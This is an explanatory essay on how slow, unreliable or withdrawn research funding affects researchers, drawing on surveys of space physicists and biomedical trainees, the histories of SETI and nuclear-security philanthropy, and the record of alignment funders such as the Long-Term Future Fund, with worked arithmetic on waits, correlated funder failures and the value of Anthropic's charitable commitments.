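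These patterns do not prove that the right people left. A young psychologist may have few first-author papers because she never had the money or time to lead a project. A machine-learning researcher who stops appearing at two conferences may be working at a company that publishes little.

Sorting also explains departures in general better than it explains the extra departures after a near miss. In Wang and colleagues' study, the winners and near misses had equally good records before the decision. Among those who stayed, the two groups' earlier records were still equally good. Suppose the 80 winners who stayed and the 68 near misses who stayed both averaged 10 papers before applying. The 12 extra people who left must then have averaged about 10 as well. If the rejection had mainly removed weak scientists, the near misses who stayed would have had better earlier records than the winners who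 stayed.

The comparison may not detect a moderate amount of sorting. If those 12 had averaged only 7 papers, the remaining 68 would have averaged about 10.5, a difference that a study of this size could easily miss. Past papers are also a poor measure of promise early in a career. Even so, the sorting argument is much stronger for applicants far below the line than for those just below it, who learn little about their ability from the decision.

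Narrowly rejected applicants often do not know how close they came. In *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study*, Traag told Times Higher Education that funders often give only a yes or no, and could do more to encourage highly ranked applicants who were rejected to try again. Bol and colleagues likewise suggest telling applicants how close they came to being funded, which would cost almost nothing. Neither study tested whether this works, but it would at least help a strong applicant avoid treating a narrow rejection as a judgment on her whole career.

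### How a rejection differs from a delay

A prompt rejection at least leaves an applicant free to make other plans. The biologist Lauren Porter describes one in *Tales of the unexpected*. Near the end of her postdoc, with less than a year of funding left, she applied for an NIH award meant to help her start her own laboratory. An administrative problem at her institution made the application seven minutes late, and a week later the NIH told her it would not consider it. She was devastated, but she still had most of the year to look for something else, and on a mentor's advice she turned to a private research campus that supports independent scientists. She now runs a laboratory at the NIH. If the answer had taken six months, as decisions in the Swiss program did, she would have lost at least half of her remaining time.

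Studies of near misses provide almost no evidence of the harm done by waiting for a decision. Winners and losers in the same round usually wait about equally long, so comparing them cancels out most of the effect of waiting. Applicants who took another job and withdrew before the decision may be missing from the data.

A funder that delays its decisions can also lose people it has decided to support. Suppose 10 of the 30 applicants the example fund has chosen hold job offers that expire before it answers. Each has to decide knowing only that about 30 percent of applicants succeed, and many will sensibly take the job. The 70 applicants it will reject face the same choice, and some will turn down good jobs to wait for a grant they won't get.

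## What happens to a small field when its main funder stalls?

Researchers in a small field have few funders, and often few employers outside the grant system who want their skills. In a survey of 140 space physicists within ten years of their PhDs, only 3.6 percent worked in industry (Allen, Gallardo-Lacourt and colleagues, 2026, *State of the Early Career Profession in Space Physics and Aeronomy*). A biomedical postdoc who loses a grant can look for similar work at a drug company, but a specialist in the Earth's magnetic field may well end up writing software for a bank, which protects her income but takes her out of the field.

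Small fields also tend to lose their money all at once. The NIH tax-record study found that a second grant protected a laboratory's staff, but a second grant can only do that if it continues when the first one stops.

### Two funders that fail together

Suppose a researcher has two funders, each of which fails to pay in one year out of five. If the failures are independent, both happen in the same year with probability 1/5 × 1/5, so the researcher has no funding in one year out of 25. If anything that stops one funder also stops the other, the researcher has no funding in one year out of five, the same as with a single funder. Average income over many years is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to measure this risk.

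Most real cases lie somewhere in between. With the same failure rate of one in five:

chance that both fail = 0.04 + 0.16 × r

Here r is the correlation between the funders' failures, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always coincide. At r = 0.5, the chance that the funders fail in the same year is 0.12, or about one year in eight, which is three times the chance if their failures were independent.

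American space physicists came close to a funding stall in 2025. They depend heavily on two agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The president's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut NASA's science budget by about 47 percent and the NSF's budget by about 56 percent. A researcher with grants from both agencies still depended on a single federal budget, much as an alignment researcher may have two donors whose fortunes both depend on AI companies.

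### A late call for proposals at NASA

Congress rejected most of those cuts, but NASA's grants did not return to their usual schedule. NASA normally opens ROSES, its yearly call for research proposals, in February. The 2025 call came out about five months late and offered fewer programs. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (Raptis, Gasque and colleagues, 2026) reports that NASA then said it would release the 2026 call in July 2026 but did not. In October NASA promised the next call by January 2027 and left the 2025 call open in the meantime. Even if NASA keeps that promise, the gap between calls will be 18 months, most of a two-year postdoc.

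The odds of winning a grant have also become erratic. NASA's program for early-career researchers in solar and space physics funded 13 of 47 proposals in 2022 but only 5 of 88 in 2024, when it had expected to make 8 to 12 awards. The program does not run every year, so an unsuccessful applicant may pass the ten-year eligibility limit before the next chance to apply.

For *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain*, Dzurilla, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) surveyed astrobiologists between November 2025 and February 2026 about the late call. They analyzed 142 responses, nearly half of them from PhD students. Asked "Did delayed ROSES this year impact your career?", 41.7 percent said it had not, 43.2 percent said it had, somewhat or strongly, and the rest chose a neutral answer. Asked about delayed or canceled funding from any government agency, 68.6 percent reported an effect on their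 current career and 89.3 percent reported an effect on their future career.

Four in ten young astrobiologists said that a five-month delay by an agency their field relies on had made no difference to them. That counts against the simplest version of the small-field argument, though there are reasons to expect it. A late call for proposals directly affects the people who write them, and most PhD students are paid from their supervisors' grants. About 12 of the 16 junior faculty and junior scientists reported an effect. A late call also takes time to affect anyone's pay, because the resulting grants would not have started for months. People who answered in January or February 2026 may also have been unsure which year "this year" meant.

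Space physicists were more pessimistic. Allen and colleagues surveyed them from mid-July to the start of September 2025, soon after the late call came out and while the proposed cuts were still a threat. Among other questions, they asked whether respondents were considering leaving the field.

| Answer | North America (about 98 people) | Europe (about 21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to stay | 24% | 38% |
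| Want to stay, but lack of funding may force them out | 57% | 43% |
| Want to stay, but the climate or culture is driving them away | 12% | 9.5% |
| Actively looking for a job outside the field | 7.1% | 4.8% |

Europe provides a rough baseline, since scientists there depend much less on American agencies. If the 43 percent in Europe is a normal level of worry about funding, the upheaval in the United States explains only 14 of the 57 percentage points. But the 43 percent is nine people out of 21, so the 14-point difference could be due to chance. European space physicists also had other troubles, including the end of a long-running satellite mission, so their level of worry may have been higher than normal.

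Allen and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of their respondents depended on soft money, and 74 percent preferred a better chance of a smaller grant to a worse chance of a larger one. Raptis and colleagues heard from 30 established space physicists, who had earned their PhDs between 1972 and 2016. Twenty thought the funding environment was clearly more difficult now than early in their own careers. The physicists had coped with many rejections, apparently because they expected another opportunity. But everyone in that sample had stayed in the field, and people who left in the 1970s might remember the period differently.

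### Physicists, trainees and NIH-funded laboratories

Surveys in larger fields found a similar mood. In *Existential dread*, Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe (2026) asked 54 associate professors, 96 graduate students and postdocs, and 104 undergraduates in US physics how recent changes in federal science funding had affected their research. More than half of each group answered "negative" or "very negative," and the professors were the most negative.

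Sundstrom and colleagues did not rely on volunteers with a grievance, since 55 of the 56 professors they invited took part and the students answered while registering for conferences. But the samples were unusual, because all the professors held private grants worth up to $1.3 million and the conferences were for women and gender minorities in physics. One professor had decided not to take on any new students or postdocs that year. A count of departures would miss the people who might have filled those places, because they never joined.

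In *The ship is going down and we are powerless*, Mastej, Do and Salles (2025) surveyed faculty in NIH training programs and received 277 complete responses from 490 invitations. Only about a third said they would be at least somewhat likely to choose a scientific career if they were graduate students now. This measures morale, and there were no answers from before 2025 to compare it with. Hammond, Flores and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller pilot, reported in *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*, with 30 early-career researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and the team's own contacts. They found that 17 of the 30 were considering leaving academic research.

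In the largest survey of trainees, Azoulay and colleagues wrote to more than 13,000 young biomedical researchers and heard from about 7 percent. The share expecting to stay in academia reportedly fell from 66 to 44 percent, but respondents may have remembered their earlier feelings as rosier than they were. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026) describes a check for this bias. About a quarter of the respondents had answered one of the questions, on satisfaction with their PhD, before the end of 2024, and their recollections showed no sign of the bias. This makes the reported fall more believable, although the check did not cover the questions about leaving.

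### How many of the worried actually leave?

People hurt by a funding crisis have more reason to answer a survey about it, which can greatly skew the results even when everyone answers honestly. Allen and colleagues received 140 responses, about 14 percent of the roughly 1,010 early-career space physicists listed by their professional society. (The response rate could be as high as 32 percent, since many members are probably inactive.) If 200 of 1,000 members feared losing their careers, and 30 percent of them responded compared with 10 percent of the other 800, the survey would receive 60 responses from the first group and 80 from the second. Then 43 percent of respondents would be afraid, compared with 20 percent of all members.

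In a March 2025 reader poll by the journal *Nature*, 75 percent of PhD students said they were considering leaving the United States, according to Eos' *Majority of polled scientists considering leaving United States signaling brain drain*. In Azoulay and colleagues' survey the same month, which went to a list of named laboratories, 72 percent of trainees still thought they were likely to stay. The two figures do not contradict each other, because someone can consider leaving and still expect to stay, but a headline based on the poll would give a very different impression from one based on the survey.

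A survey of intentions does not measure departures, even if it is unbiased. Someone who fears in 2025 that lack of money may force her out may win a grant in 2026. The survey of NIH-supported researchers comes closer to measuring departures, because 13 percent said their laboratories had lost people to other countries. If every laboratory had ten members and the affected ones lost one each, that would be only 1.3 percent of all staff. Researchers also faced pressures other than money. Ostertag (2026) notes in *13 Percent of NIH Researchers Reported That Their Labs Lost Researchers* that 14 percent said immigration policies had forced people to turn down offers from NIH-supported laboratories.

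The best counts of departures come from employers' records. Dzurilla and colleagues cite an analysis in *Science* which found that 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology or health left US government jobs in one year, 14 percent of those employed at the end of 2024. But some of them may still be doing research elsewhere.

It will take years to learn how many of the worried researchers leave, and whether they return. One of the established space physicists finished a PhD in 1972, as NASA's budget was shrinking after the Moon landings, then taught high school and worked as a laboratory technician before finding a badly paid postdoc. Two older cases show what happens to a whole field over a longer period.

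### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence after 1993

In October 1992 NASA began a radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Less than a year later Congress canceled it through a last-minute amendment by Senator Richard Bryan. Bryan also made it known that NASA's entire budget would be at risk if SETI ever reappeared in it, according to Wright (2019), in *Searches for Technosignatures*. Researchers could not turn to the NSF, the field's other federal funder, because its call for proposals explicitly banned SETI from 1993, as the astronomer Jill Tarter recalls in Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*.

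Wright counts nine grants from the two agencies for actual searches between 1993 and 2019, worth $4.7 million in total. The first began in 2001, and from then on the funding averaged about $260,000 a year, enough for one or two full-time researchers nationwide.

Private donors, each giving more than $10 million, kept part of the field going. The estate of Barney Oliver supported the SETI Institute, a nonprofit in California, and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for its telescope array. Later the investor Yuri Milner funded a search based at the University of California, Berkeley. Most other SETI researchers stayed in research but mostly stopped working on SETI. They became what Wright calls "hobbyists," who wrote papers in their spare time about searches they would do if anyone paid for them.

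Wright gives no headcount for the NASA program before its cancellation, so his figures don't show what share of its staff left. He reports that only five people in the United States had ever earned a PhD in the physical sciences with SETI as the main subject, and that only two of them were still astronomers in 2019. The cancellation alone doesn't explain why there were so few, because all five earned their degrees between 1998 and 2013, which means the country had produced no such PhDs before 1993 either. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030*, a 2019 appeal for federal money, describes the field's research ecosystem as "largely destroyed." On this evidence, that is an overstatement, at least for doctoral training, because little of it existed before the cancellation.

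The more likely damage is that a generation of astronomers never entered the field. Twenty-five years after the cancellation, NASA called a workshop on technosignatures because it had little expertise of its own. The workshop's report, *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), found virtually no graduate teaching on the subject. Participants said that answering some of NASA's questions well would first require training and supporting new scientists.

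Some money then returned. In early 2019 NASA explicitly invited proposals on "technosignatures" (detectable signs of alien technology) in two of its programs. *SETI in 2020* (Wright, 2021) reports a new research center at Penn State and two new NASA grants, to Jean-Luc Margot at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Ann Marie Cody at the SETI Institute. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) counts 11 NASA technosignature grants from 1994 to 2024, worth about $4.2 million. Wright had counted only four NASA grants by 2019, so if the two lists use similar definitions, most of the 11 came in the last five or six years of that period.

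The new money seems to have attracted new people more than it brought back those who had left. Several leaders of the revival held posts at universities such as Penn State, Rochester and UCLA, where they did not need SETI grants to stay employed. None of these accounts describes a former NASA searcher who left science and returned. The revival is also fragile. In 2022 NASA again narrowed one of the two programs, this time to projects that advance the study of planets around other stars, which excludes much of SETI.

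### Nuclear security after MacArthur

The funder of nuclear security research gave much more warning. The field includes the analysts, advocates and academics outside government who try to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) put private giving to the field at about $47 million a year, about $15 million of it from the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon wrote that people like him could not have made a profession of arms control without MacArthur and a few other foundations.

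At the end of 2020, the MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the field. It set aside $30 million for final grants and scheduled the last payments for the end of 2023, according to its report *A year of critical work and tough calls*. About $12.8 million was flexible support for 10 organizations it regarded as anchors of the field. An analyst at one of these organizations had up to three years to find other money or another job, whereas NASA's SETI researchers had almost no notice.

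Toma expected total giving to fall by only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, planned to give around $10 million a year. But Longview had been counting on the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and it had only about $500,000 to give in 2023. Without Longview's $10 million, Toma's figures imply total giving of about $32 million, a fall of nearly a third. MacArthur and FTX stopped paying for unrelated reasons, so this was the unlucky one-year-in-25 case, and it shows that having independent funders reduces the risk but does not remove it.

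We know even less about who left than we do for SETI. Toma predicted, with "very high confidence," a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. She wrote this 18 months before the last payments, in a report urging other donors to step in, and nobody seems to have counted the departures since. Some analysts may have moved to government, which employs many more people to work on nuclear weapons than charities do. They could still use their expertise there, but could no longer criticize official policy as freely.

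There is a little evidence that the field's small size made things worse. MacArthur closed four large programs within a few years. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said that nuclear security was in the most trouble because it had so few other funders. This comparison is useful because it covers several fields that lost the same funder, but it relies on the grantees' opinions.

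Some of the job losses may not have hurt the field. Toma, who wanted more money for nuclear security, also thought some funders kept favorite organizations on "philanthropic life-support" for years. She suggested that MacArthur's exit might be a good moment for some groups to merge or close.

New money arrived in January 2026, when a group of funders that includes Longview made its first awards (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). The group received nearly 500 applications from around the world and funded 12, for a total of $5.44 million, a little over a third of what MacArthur used to give in a year. The applications show that many people still want to do this work, though many of them may never have depended on MacArthur. Most of the winners were established institutions, such as MIT and the Atlantic Council.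 Since only about one in 40 applications was funded, an analyst who had found a steady job elsewhere would have had little reason to leave it.

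## How fast and how reliable have alignment funders been?

Funders of alignment research publish little about how quickly they answer applicants. The fullest record comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the small-grant fund that closed in August 2026. It usually replied in about a month, but a minority of applicants waited far longer. In 2023 it could not fund every project it wanted to support. Slow decisions and a shortage of money can have different causes, since the LTFF first became unreliable while it was giving away about seven times as much as in 2020.

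### Four times the applications

In 2020 the LTFF ran three fixed rounds a year, and its part-time managers could set aside time for each. In 2021 it began accepting applications at any time and aimed to answer most of them within 21 days, according to *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)*. Asya Bergal, who became chair that year, had pushed for rolling applications. She thought they greatly increased the fund's impact by bringing in good projects that other funders would have missed, but they also created a lot of work.

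| Period | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| Year to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| 2023 | about 911 | 196 | 22% |

(The last two rows overlap by about three months.) The value of the grants rose from about $1.3 million in 2020 to $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Applicants that year were nearly twice as likely to succeed as those in 2020, so a lack of money does not explain why the fund was already struggling to reply on time.

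A lack of staff explains it better. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and three other funds, had one full-time employee, and the LTFF's managers mostly spent 3 to 10 hours a week on it. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session posted by fund manager Linchuan Zhang under the pen name Linch, another manager estimated that the fund ran on about 1.5 full-time equivalents. At 2,000 hours a year per full-time job, that comes to about three and a half hours for each of the 878 applications. In that time a manager had to read the proposal, question the applicant and check references. Other managers then voted, the chair reviewed the evaluation, and some grants also needed legal review.

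The same manager guessed that one team at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. That is roughly 50 grants per person, compared with about 170 at the LTFF. But Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger on average and presumably needed more checking, so the LTFF's managers did not necessarily have three times the workload.

When Bergal announced in 2023 that she was stepping down, she accepted a fair share of the blame and described what had gone wrong. The managers had other jobs and no formal boss at the fund, so she could not count on them, or on herself, to work regular hours. Rolling applications had replaced three shared deadlines with hundreds of separate ones. Managers kept leaving, and she had to spend more time on applications handled by their replacements, which made her a bottleneck. Hiring was difficult,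 especially in technical alignment, because good researchers generally preferred to do research. She was not convinced they should do anything else, and thought her doubts had made her a poor recruiter.

Linch thought part of the problem was that the chair, Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy and was unsure which job did more good.

### A month for most, much longer for some

*Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a median response time of 29 days for applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal put the mean at 54 days, but that figure covered the fund's whole history and she called it very unstable. A mean so far above the median usually comes from a few very long waits. For example, if nine applicants wait 29 days each and a tenth waits 279 days, the median is 29 days and the mean is 54. On day 30, the tenth applicant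 cannot know that the reply is still about eight months away.

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, later gave better figures. Across all its funds, people who had applied in the previous 90 days had waited an average of 25 days and a median of 20. This method misses the longest waits, since nobody who applied in the previous 90 days can have waited longer than that. One critic suggested looking only at applications at least three months old and reporting how long the slowest 5 percent took.

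There is a rough way to check the average. In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking:

average wait = number of people waiting ÷ number arriving per day

Parikh said the LTFF had more than 100 applications open at the time. In 2023 it received about 2.5 a day, which implies an average wait of at least 40 days. The LTFF may have been slower than the other funds in Parikh's figures, or its queue may have been growing, but 25 days was probably too optimistic an estimate of an alignment researcher's wait.

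Applicants who filled in a feedback form rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5. Parikh did not have the response rate available, and people still waiting for a decision are unlikely to have filled in the form. He thought the length of the process caused at most 5 percent of withdrawals, though EA Funds did not record why people withdrew.

### The managers' defense

The managers could reasonably argue that their fund was fast for a philanthropic funder. A fundraiser with long experience at ordinary nonprofits guessed that replying within two months would be faster than about 80 percent of institutional funders, most of which take three to six months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round takes even longer. Parikh had heard similar complaints about every established funder in the field and doubted that Open Philanthropy was any faster.

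The LTFF was also cheap to run. In 16 months its managers evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended over 300 grants, and Parikh put operating costs at less than 4 percent of the money granted. He thought most of the long delays had different causes, such as a legal complication or a bug in the tracking software. A fund could avoid more of these delays by hiring more staff, but it would then have less money to grant.

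The comparison with ordinary foundations is less convincing from the applicant's side. A charity usually has other income and keeps paying its staff while it waits, but many of the LTFF's applicants were individuals asking for their own salaries. The fund also missed its own targets. In September 2023 it still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, but the average wait was about two months, so many applicants must have waited longer.

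The managers disagreed about how bad this was. Zhang thought it was fair to say the fund had failed at the basics, while Parikh thought that was unfair unless the fund was doing worse than its peers. They agreed that the fund should have given applicants more realistic estimates, but thought this would have raised its impact by at most 10 percent. That figure may be right if nearly all applicants wait patiently, but it would be too low if those with the best outside offers give up first.

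### Larger funders publish even less

Coefficient Giving does not seem to publish comparable figures for its reply times. In September 2023, it had one person working full time on technical AI safety grants and no open call for such research, according to a staff member who answered questions in Linch's session. An LTFF manager there guessed that if most LTFF grantees applied to Coefficient Giving instead, they would wait many months or be told it had no time to evaluate them. Another employee thought a three-month wait was more defensible for projects above $500,000 than for small ones, and wished replies were generally faster. These remarks are three years old, and Coefficient Giving has since opened new calls, so they are weak evidence of how it performs now.

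Governments have become more important funders. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for its first round, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. That was about one in 13 of all applications and six in ten of those shortlisted. A two-stage process like this spares most applicants the work of a full proposal and can reject them sooner, but AISI does not report how long either stage took. The project launched in July 2025, and AISI announced the first grants ahead of a second round planned for summer 2026, so the first round took less than a year from launch to awards.

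The three awards that AISI describes in detail went to a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a team led by economists at Yale and MIT, and researchers at Stanford. People in posts like these can usually afford to wait for a decision. The Alignment Project is a welcome source of funding, but it is probably of limited use to someone with three months of savings and no institution.

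Public funders may also be slow to pay after they approve a grant. AISI's separate Challenge Fund originally planned to pay grantees when they finished their projects, so a small nonprofit with a year-long project would have needed a year's salaries in the bank before it started. After applicants complained in 2025, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears, which means a grantee has to cover roughly the first month.

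The AI Safety Fund ran into trouble even though its donors had not withdrawn their money. The leading AI companies and several philanthropies set it up in late 2023 with over $10 million, and it depended on a nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, to manage it and process its payments. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports 11 grants from more than 100 proposals. The calls for proposals had gone out in late 2024, so at least half a year passed before the public announcement, though some grantees may have heard earlier.

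### The money runs short

Funding became a problem for the LTFF after FTX collapsed in late 2022, because FTX's charitable fund had been a major supporter of work on AI risk. That fund's grantees and applicants now needed other funders, and applications to the LTFF rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. The LTFF's managers raised their standard for grants in response. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new standard would have excluded 28 percent of the grants the LTFF had made earlier in 2022.

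By July 2023 the LTFF had just under $1 million left, about one month's spending. The managers then put on hold about the bottom 40 percent of the grants that cleared even the new bar, and those applicants had to wait to see whether the fund could raise more.

Some applicants did not know why they were waiting. In the discussion below Bergal and colleagues' report, one said they had applied in late April and sent two emails over the next four months, with no reply. A manager apologized and said the applicant should now have received an explanation. The shortage of money had caused a funding delay for that applicant, and the silence made it worse. A prompt message saying that the project was good but the fund could not afford it would have cost no money and allowed the applicant to look for funding elsewhere.

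The shortage also slowed decisions on other applicants. The managers spent time raising money and offering good proposals to other funders. Borderline cases took longer because money was scarcer and a mistake mattered more.

These delays came at a bad time for newcomers. Many participants in the MATS training program had just applied for money to continue the projects they had begun there. In a fundraising appeal by Linch (2023), one fund manager called their applications highly time-sensitive and better than usual. Another had reviewed a batch of AI safety proposals and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, well above what the budget allowed. Because they were asking for donations, the managers had a reason to stress the quality of what they could not fund, but they were also the people best placed to judge it.

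### A fixed grant becomes a match

Open Philanthropy provided about 45 percent of the LTFF's money in 2022 according to Bergal and colleagues, or 40 percent according to Linch. In August 2023 the two organizations decided to separate. Parikh (2023), in *EA Funds organisational update*, explained that the field needed a funder clearly independent of Open Philanthropy, so that small projects would rely less on one source of money and people might be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a six-month match that would add $2 to every $1 other donors gave, up to $3.5 million.

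Parikh expected donations of about $120,000 a month, which the two-to-one match would raise to $360,000. The managers thought they could spend $1 million a month well, which left a gap of $640,000. A further $213,000 a month in donations, once matched, would have closed it.

The match made the LTFF more independent but its income less steady. Under the match, a fall in monthly donations from $120,000 to $80,000 would have cut the fund's monthly income from $360,000 to $240,000. If Open Philanthropy had instead promised a flat $240,000 a month, the same fall would have cut it only to $320,000. Donations were already unreliable, and Parikh thought they had declined over the previous year partly because cryptocurrencies and technology stocks had done badly, so some of the LTFF's smaller donors were exposed to much the same risks as its large ones.

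Still, the appeal had raised about $1.1 million for the LTFF by mid-September, or $3.3 million with the match, and Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months. Donors had used up the whole match by December. The most acute shortage therefore lasted a few months. There is no public count of how many of the grants on hold the fund eventually made, or how many of those applicants were still available.

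Applicants still faced uncertainty when the LTFF returned to dated rounds, as a trial, at the end of 2024. The application form barred any grant that ran past August 31, 2025, as commenters on *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* (2024) pointed out. The fund expected to pay out in April, so a successful applicant could have counted on about five months' support. The LTFF soon lifted the restriction, but someone deciding that winter whether to leave a steady job would have had to plan around it.

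### Why the LTFF closed

The managers gave several reasons for closing the LTFF in August 2026, none of them a shortage of money. Parikh wrote that other funders now ran large programs for technical safety, policy and people changing careers, and that such programs had hardly existed in 2017. He and his colleagues also believed they could do more good in other work. He had come to think that small grants needed full-time staff, but the fund had relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organizations. Bergal had identified much the same problem three years earlier.

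Legal difficulties also contributed. Some of the grants Parikh found most exciting went to individuals or companies, or came close to political advocacy. These grants took a lot of time and exposed the charity behind the fund to legal risk, and he found himself avoiding proposals that would be hard to process. A university grants office would rarely face this problem because it deals mostly with other institutions.

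The managers decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, the new pooled round for large donors. They also transferred almost all pending applications to it, with the applicants' permission. This was much better than leaving people with nothing, but anyone who had already waited months for the LTFF now had to wait for another process.

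The rest of the money went to the LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. EA Funds made fast and reliable replies a top priority but declined to name a target response time until it was sure it could meet one. It warned that replies would be slower in the first few months and promised a report with figures before the end of 2026. This is more honest than the LTFF's old website, but for now applicants know even less about how long they will wait.

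The new fund may also run short of money before anyone can judge how well it works. Its starting balance is about what the LTFF spent in one month in spring 2023, and roughly enough to pay for the example fund's 30 grants once.

### The same names behind several funds

Applicants have more programs to choose from than they did in 2023, so a slow reply from any one should do less harm. But the programs share many donors. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences all support both the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund. Jaan Tallinn, whose money funds two other programs in the field, has also given to the AI Safety Fund.

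The Alignment Project has the most varied funding of these, with support from British, Canadian and Australian public bodies as well as companies and private donors. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the project's £27 million, about a fifth. If AI companies had to cut their giving, a program like this could probably continue at a smaller scale, while one that relied on those companies' shareholders might have to stop.

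### What Anthropic's listing could bring, and when

On November 18, 2026, Anthropic went public at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The next day, TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments could be worth $156 billion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). That figure excludes the founders' personal pledges. The money would arrive through three channels.

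| Source | Approximate value | When it could be spent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet |
| Staff pledges and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | For most staff, by about mid-May 2027 |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Some around May 2027, all by November 2027 |

The dates depend on lockups, periods after a listing in which insiders may not sell their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring. The lockups could end somewhat earlier, after the company publishes its quarterly results. Once they end, a donor may still put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives an immediate tax deduction but has no deadline for passing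 the money on to charities. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic calls them revocable in its filing.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to alignment research. Employees can choose any cause, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are hoping for a share. Bradley Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the Public Benefit Fund and says much of its safety research will stay in-house. But even a tiny share would transform small-grant funding in the field. One-thousandth of $144 billion is $144 million, about four times what the LTFF gave away in its entire existence.

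This money will do little for anyone whose grant ends before the spring. A researcher who runs out of funding in February 2027, for example, will still have to rely on existing donors and programs.

### More money could also be less steady

The value of these commitments changes with Anthropic's share price. The stock traded at around $95 when TechCrunch made its estimate and closed at $87.64 on November 23. Canelakes calculates that the drop reduced the $156 billion to about $144 billion in two trading days.

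A movement of that size might not affect any grants, but a crash would. At $87.64 a share, a donor who wants to pay 100 researchers $70,000 each has to sell about 80,000 shares a year. If the price fell by 80 percent, the scenario Chen asked informed people about, the same number of shares would pay for only 20. The donor could keep paying all 100 by selling five times as many shares, but would run out of shares much sooner.

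The value of the Public Benefit Fund could swing more widely than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund for every 50 percent rise in value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 listing price. If the shares reached $124.50 and the board did so, the fund would own about 7 percent of the company instead of 5. A 50 percent rise in the share price would then have increased the fund's value by about 110 percent. Charities that hired because of such a rise would be at serious financial risk if the price fell back.

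A crash could also send more people to the remaining funders, as happened after FTX collapsed. AI companies employ many of the field's researchers and might lay some of them off just as donors became poorer. If the money available for grants fell by half and applications rose by half, the money per application would fall by two-thirds.

If Anthropic's commitments fell in value by 80 percent, they would still be worth about $29 billion, and alignment research might well receive more than it did in 2023. This is a good reason not to expect a repeat of the LTFF's crisis on the same scale. But people whom an organization hired when its income peaked could still lose their jobs, because those jobs depend on its income staying near that level.

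Once donors are free to sell their shares, they can greatly reduce the effect of a later crash by moving the money into safer investments or paying several years of a grant in advance. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna have already moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, but that alone does not protect its value if the nonprofit keeps the shares. Most employees cannot sell until the lockups end.

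The funding also raises a question of independence. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' market value. A grantee whose research damaged confidence in Anthropic could, in principle, reduce its own future funding. One paper is unlikely to move the share price that much, but donors who still hold the stock have a financial interest in what their grantees publish.

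More money will not necessarily bring faster decisions either. The LTFF's replies became less reliable as its grants grew, because applications increased much faster than staff time. Parikh doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field is shorter of people who can spot important ideas that others have missed. He agrees, however, that dedicated staff make a large difference for small grants. When the Transformative AI Fund opened, it had one full-time grantmaker and was hiring a second.

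## Is alignment research losing people because of its grant process?

Alignment research probably loses some people each year because of its grant process, but nobody has counted them, and the best-documented departures had several causes. A slow decision clearly contributed in only one public case. In the others, funders said no, a group could no longer use money it was relying on, or the person had other reasons to leave. Most survey respondents who trained for the field have stayed in it, though often in short-term positions.

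### A group that ran out of money while it waited

AI Safety Support gave newcomers to the field someone to talk to, and offered free health coaching, fiscal sponsorship and an online chat group for alignment researchers. In 2023 it ran out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to answer an application, and its director announced an indefinite pause. A few days later he learned that the LTFF had not answered because it was short of money too. He reasoned that his application must have met the fund's usual standard, since the fund would otherwise have rejected it already.

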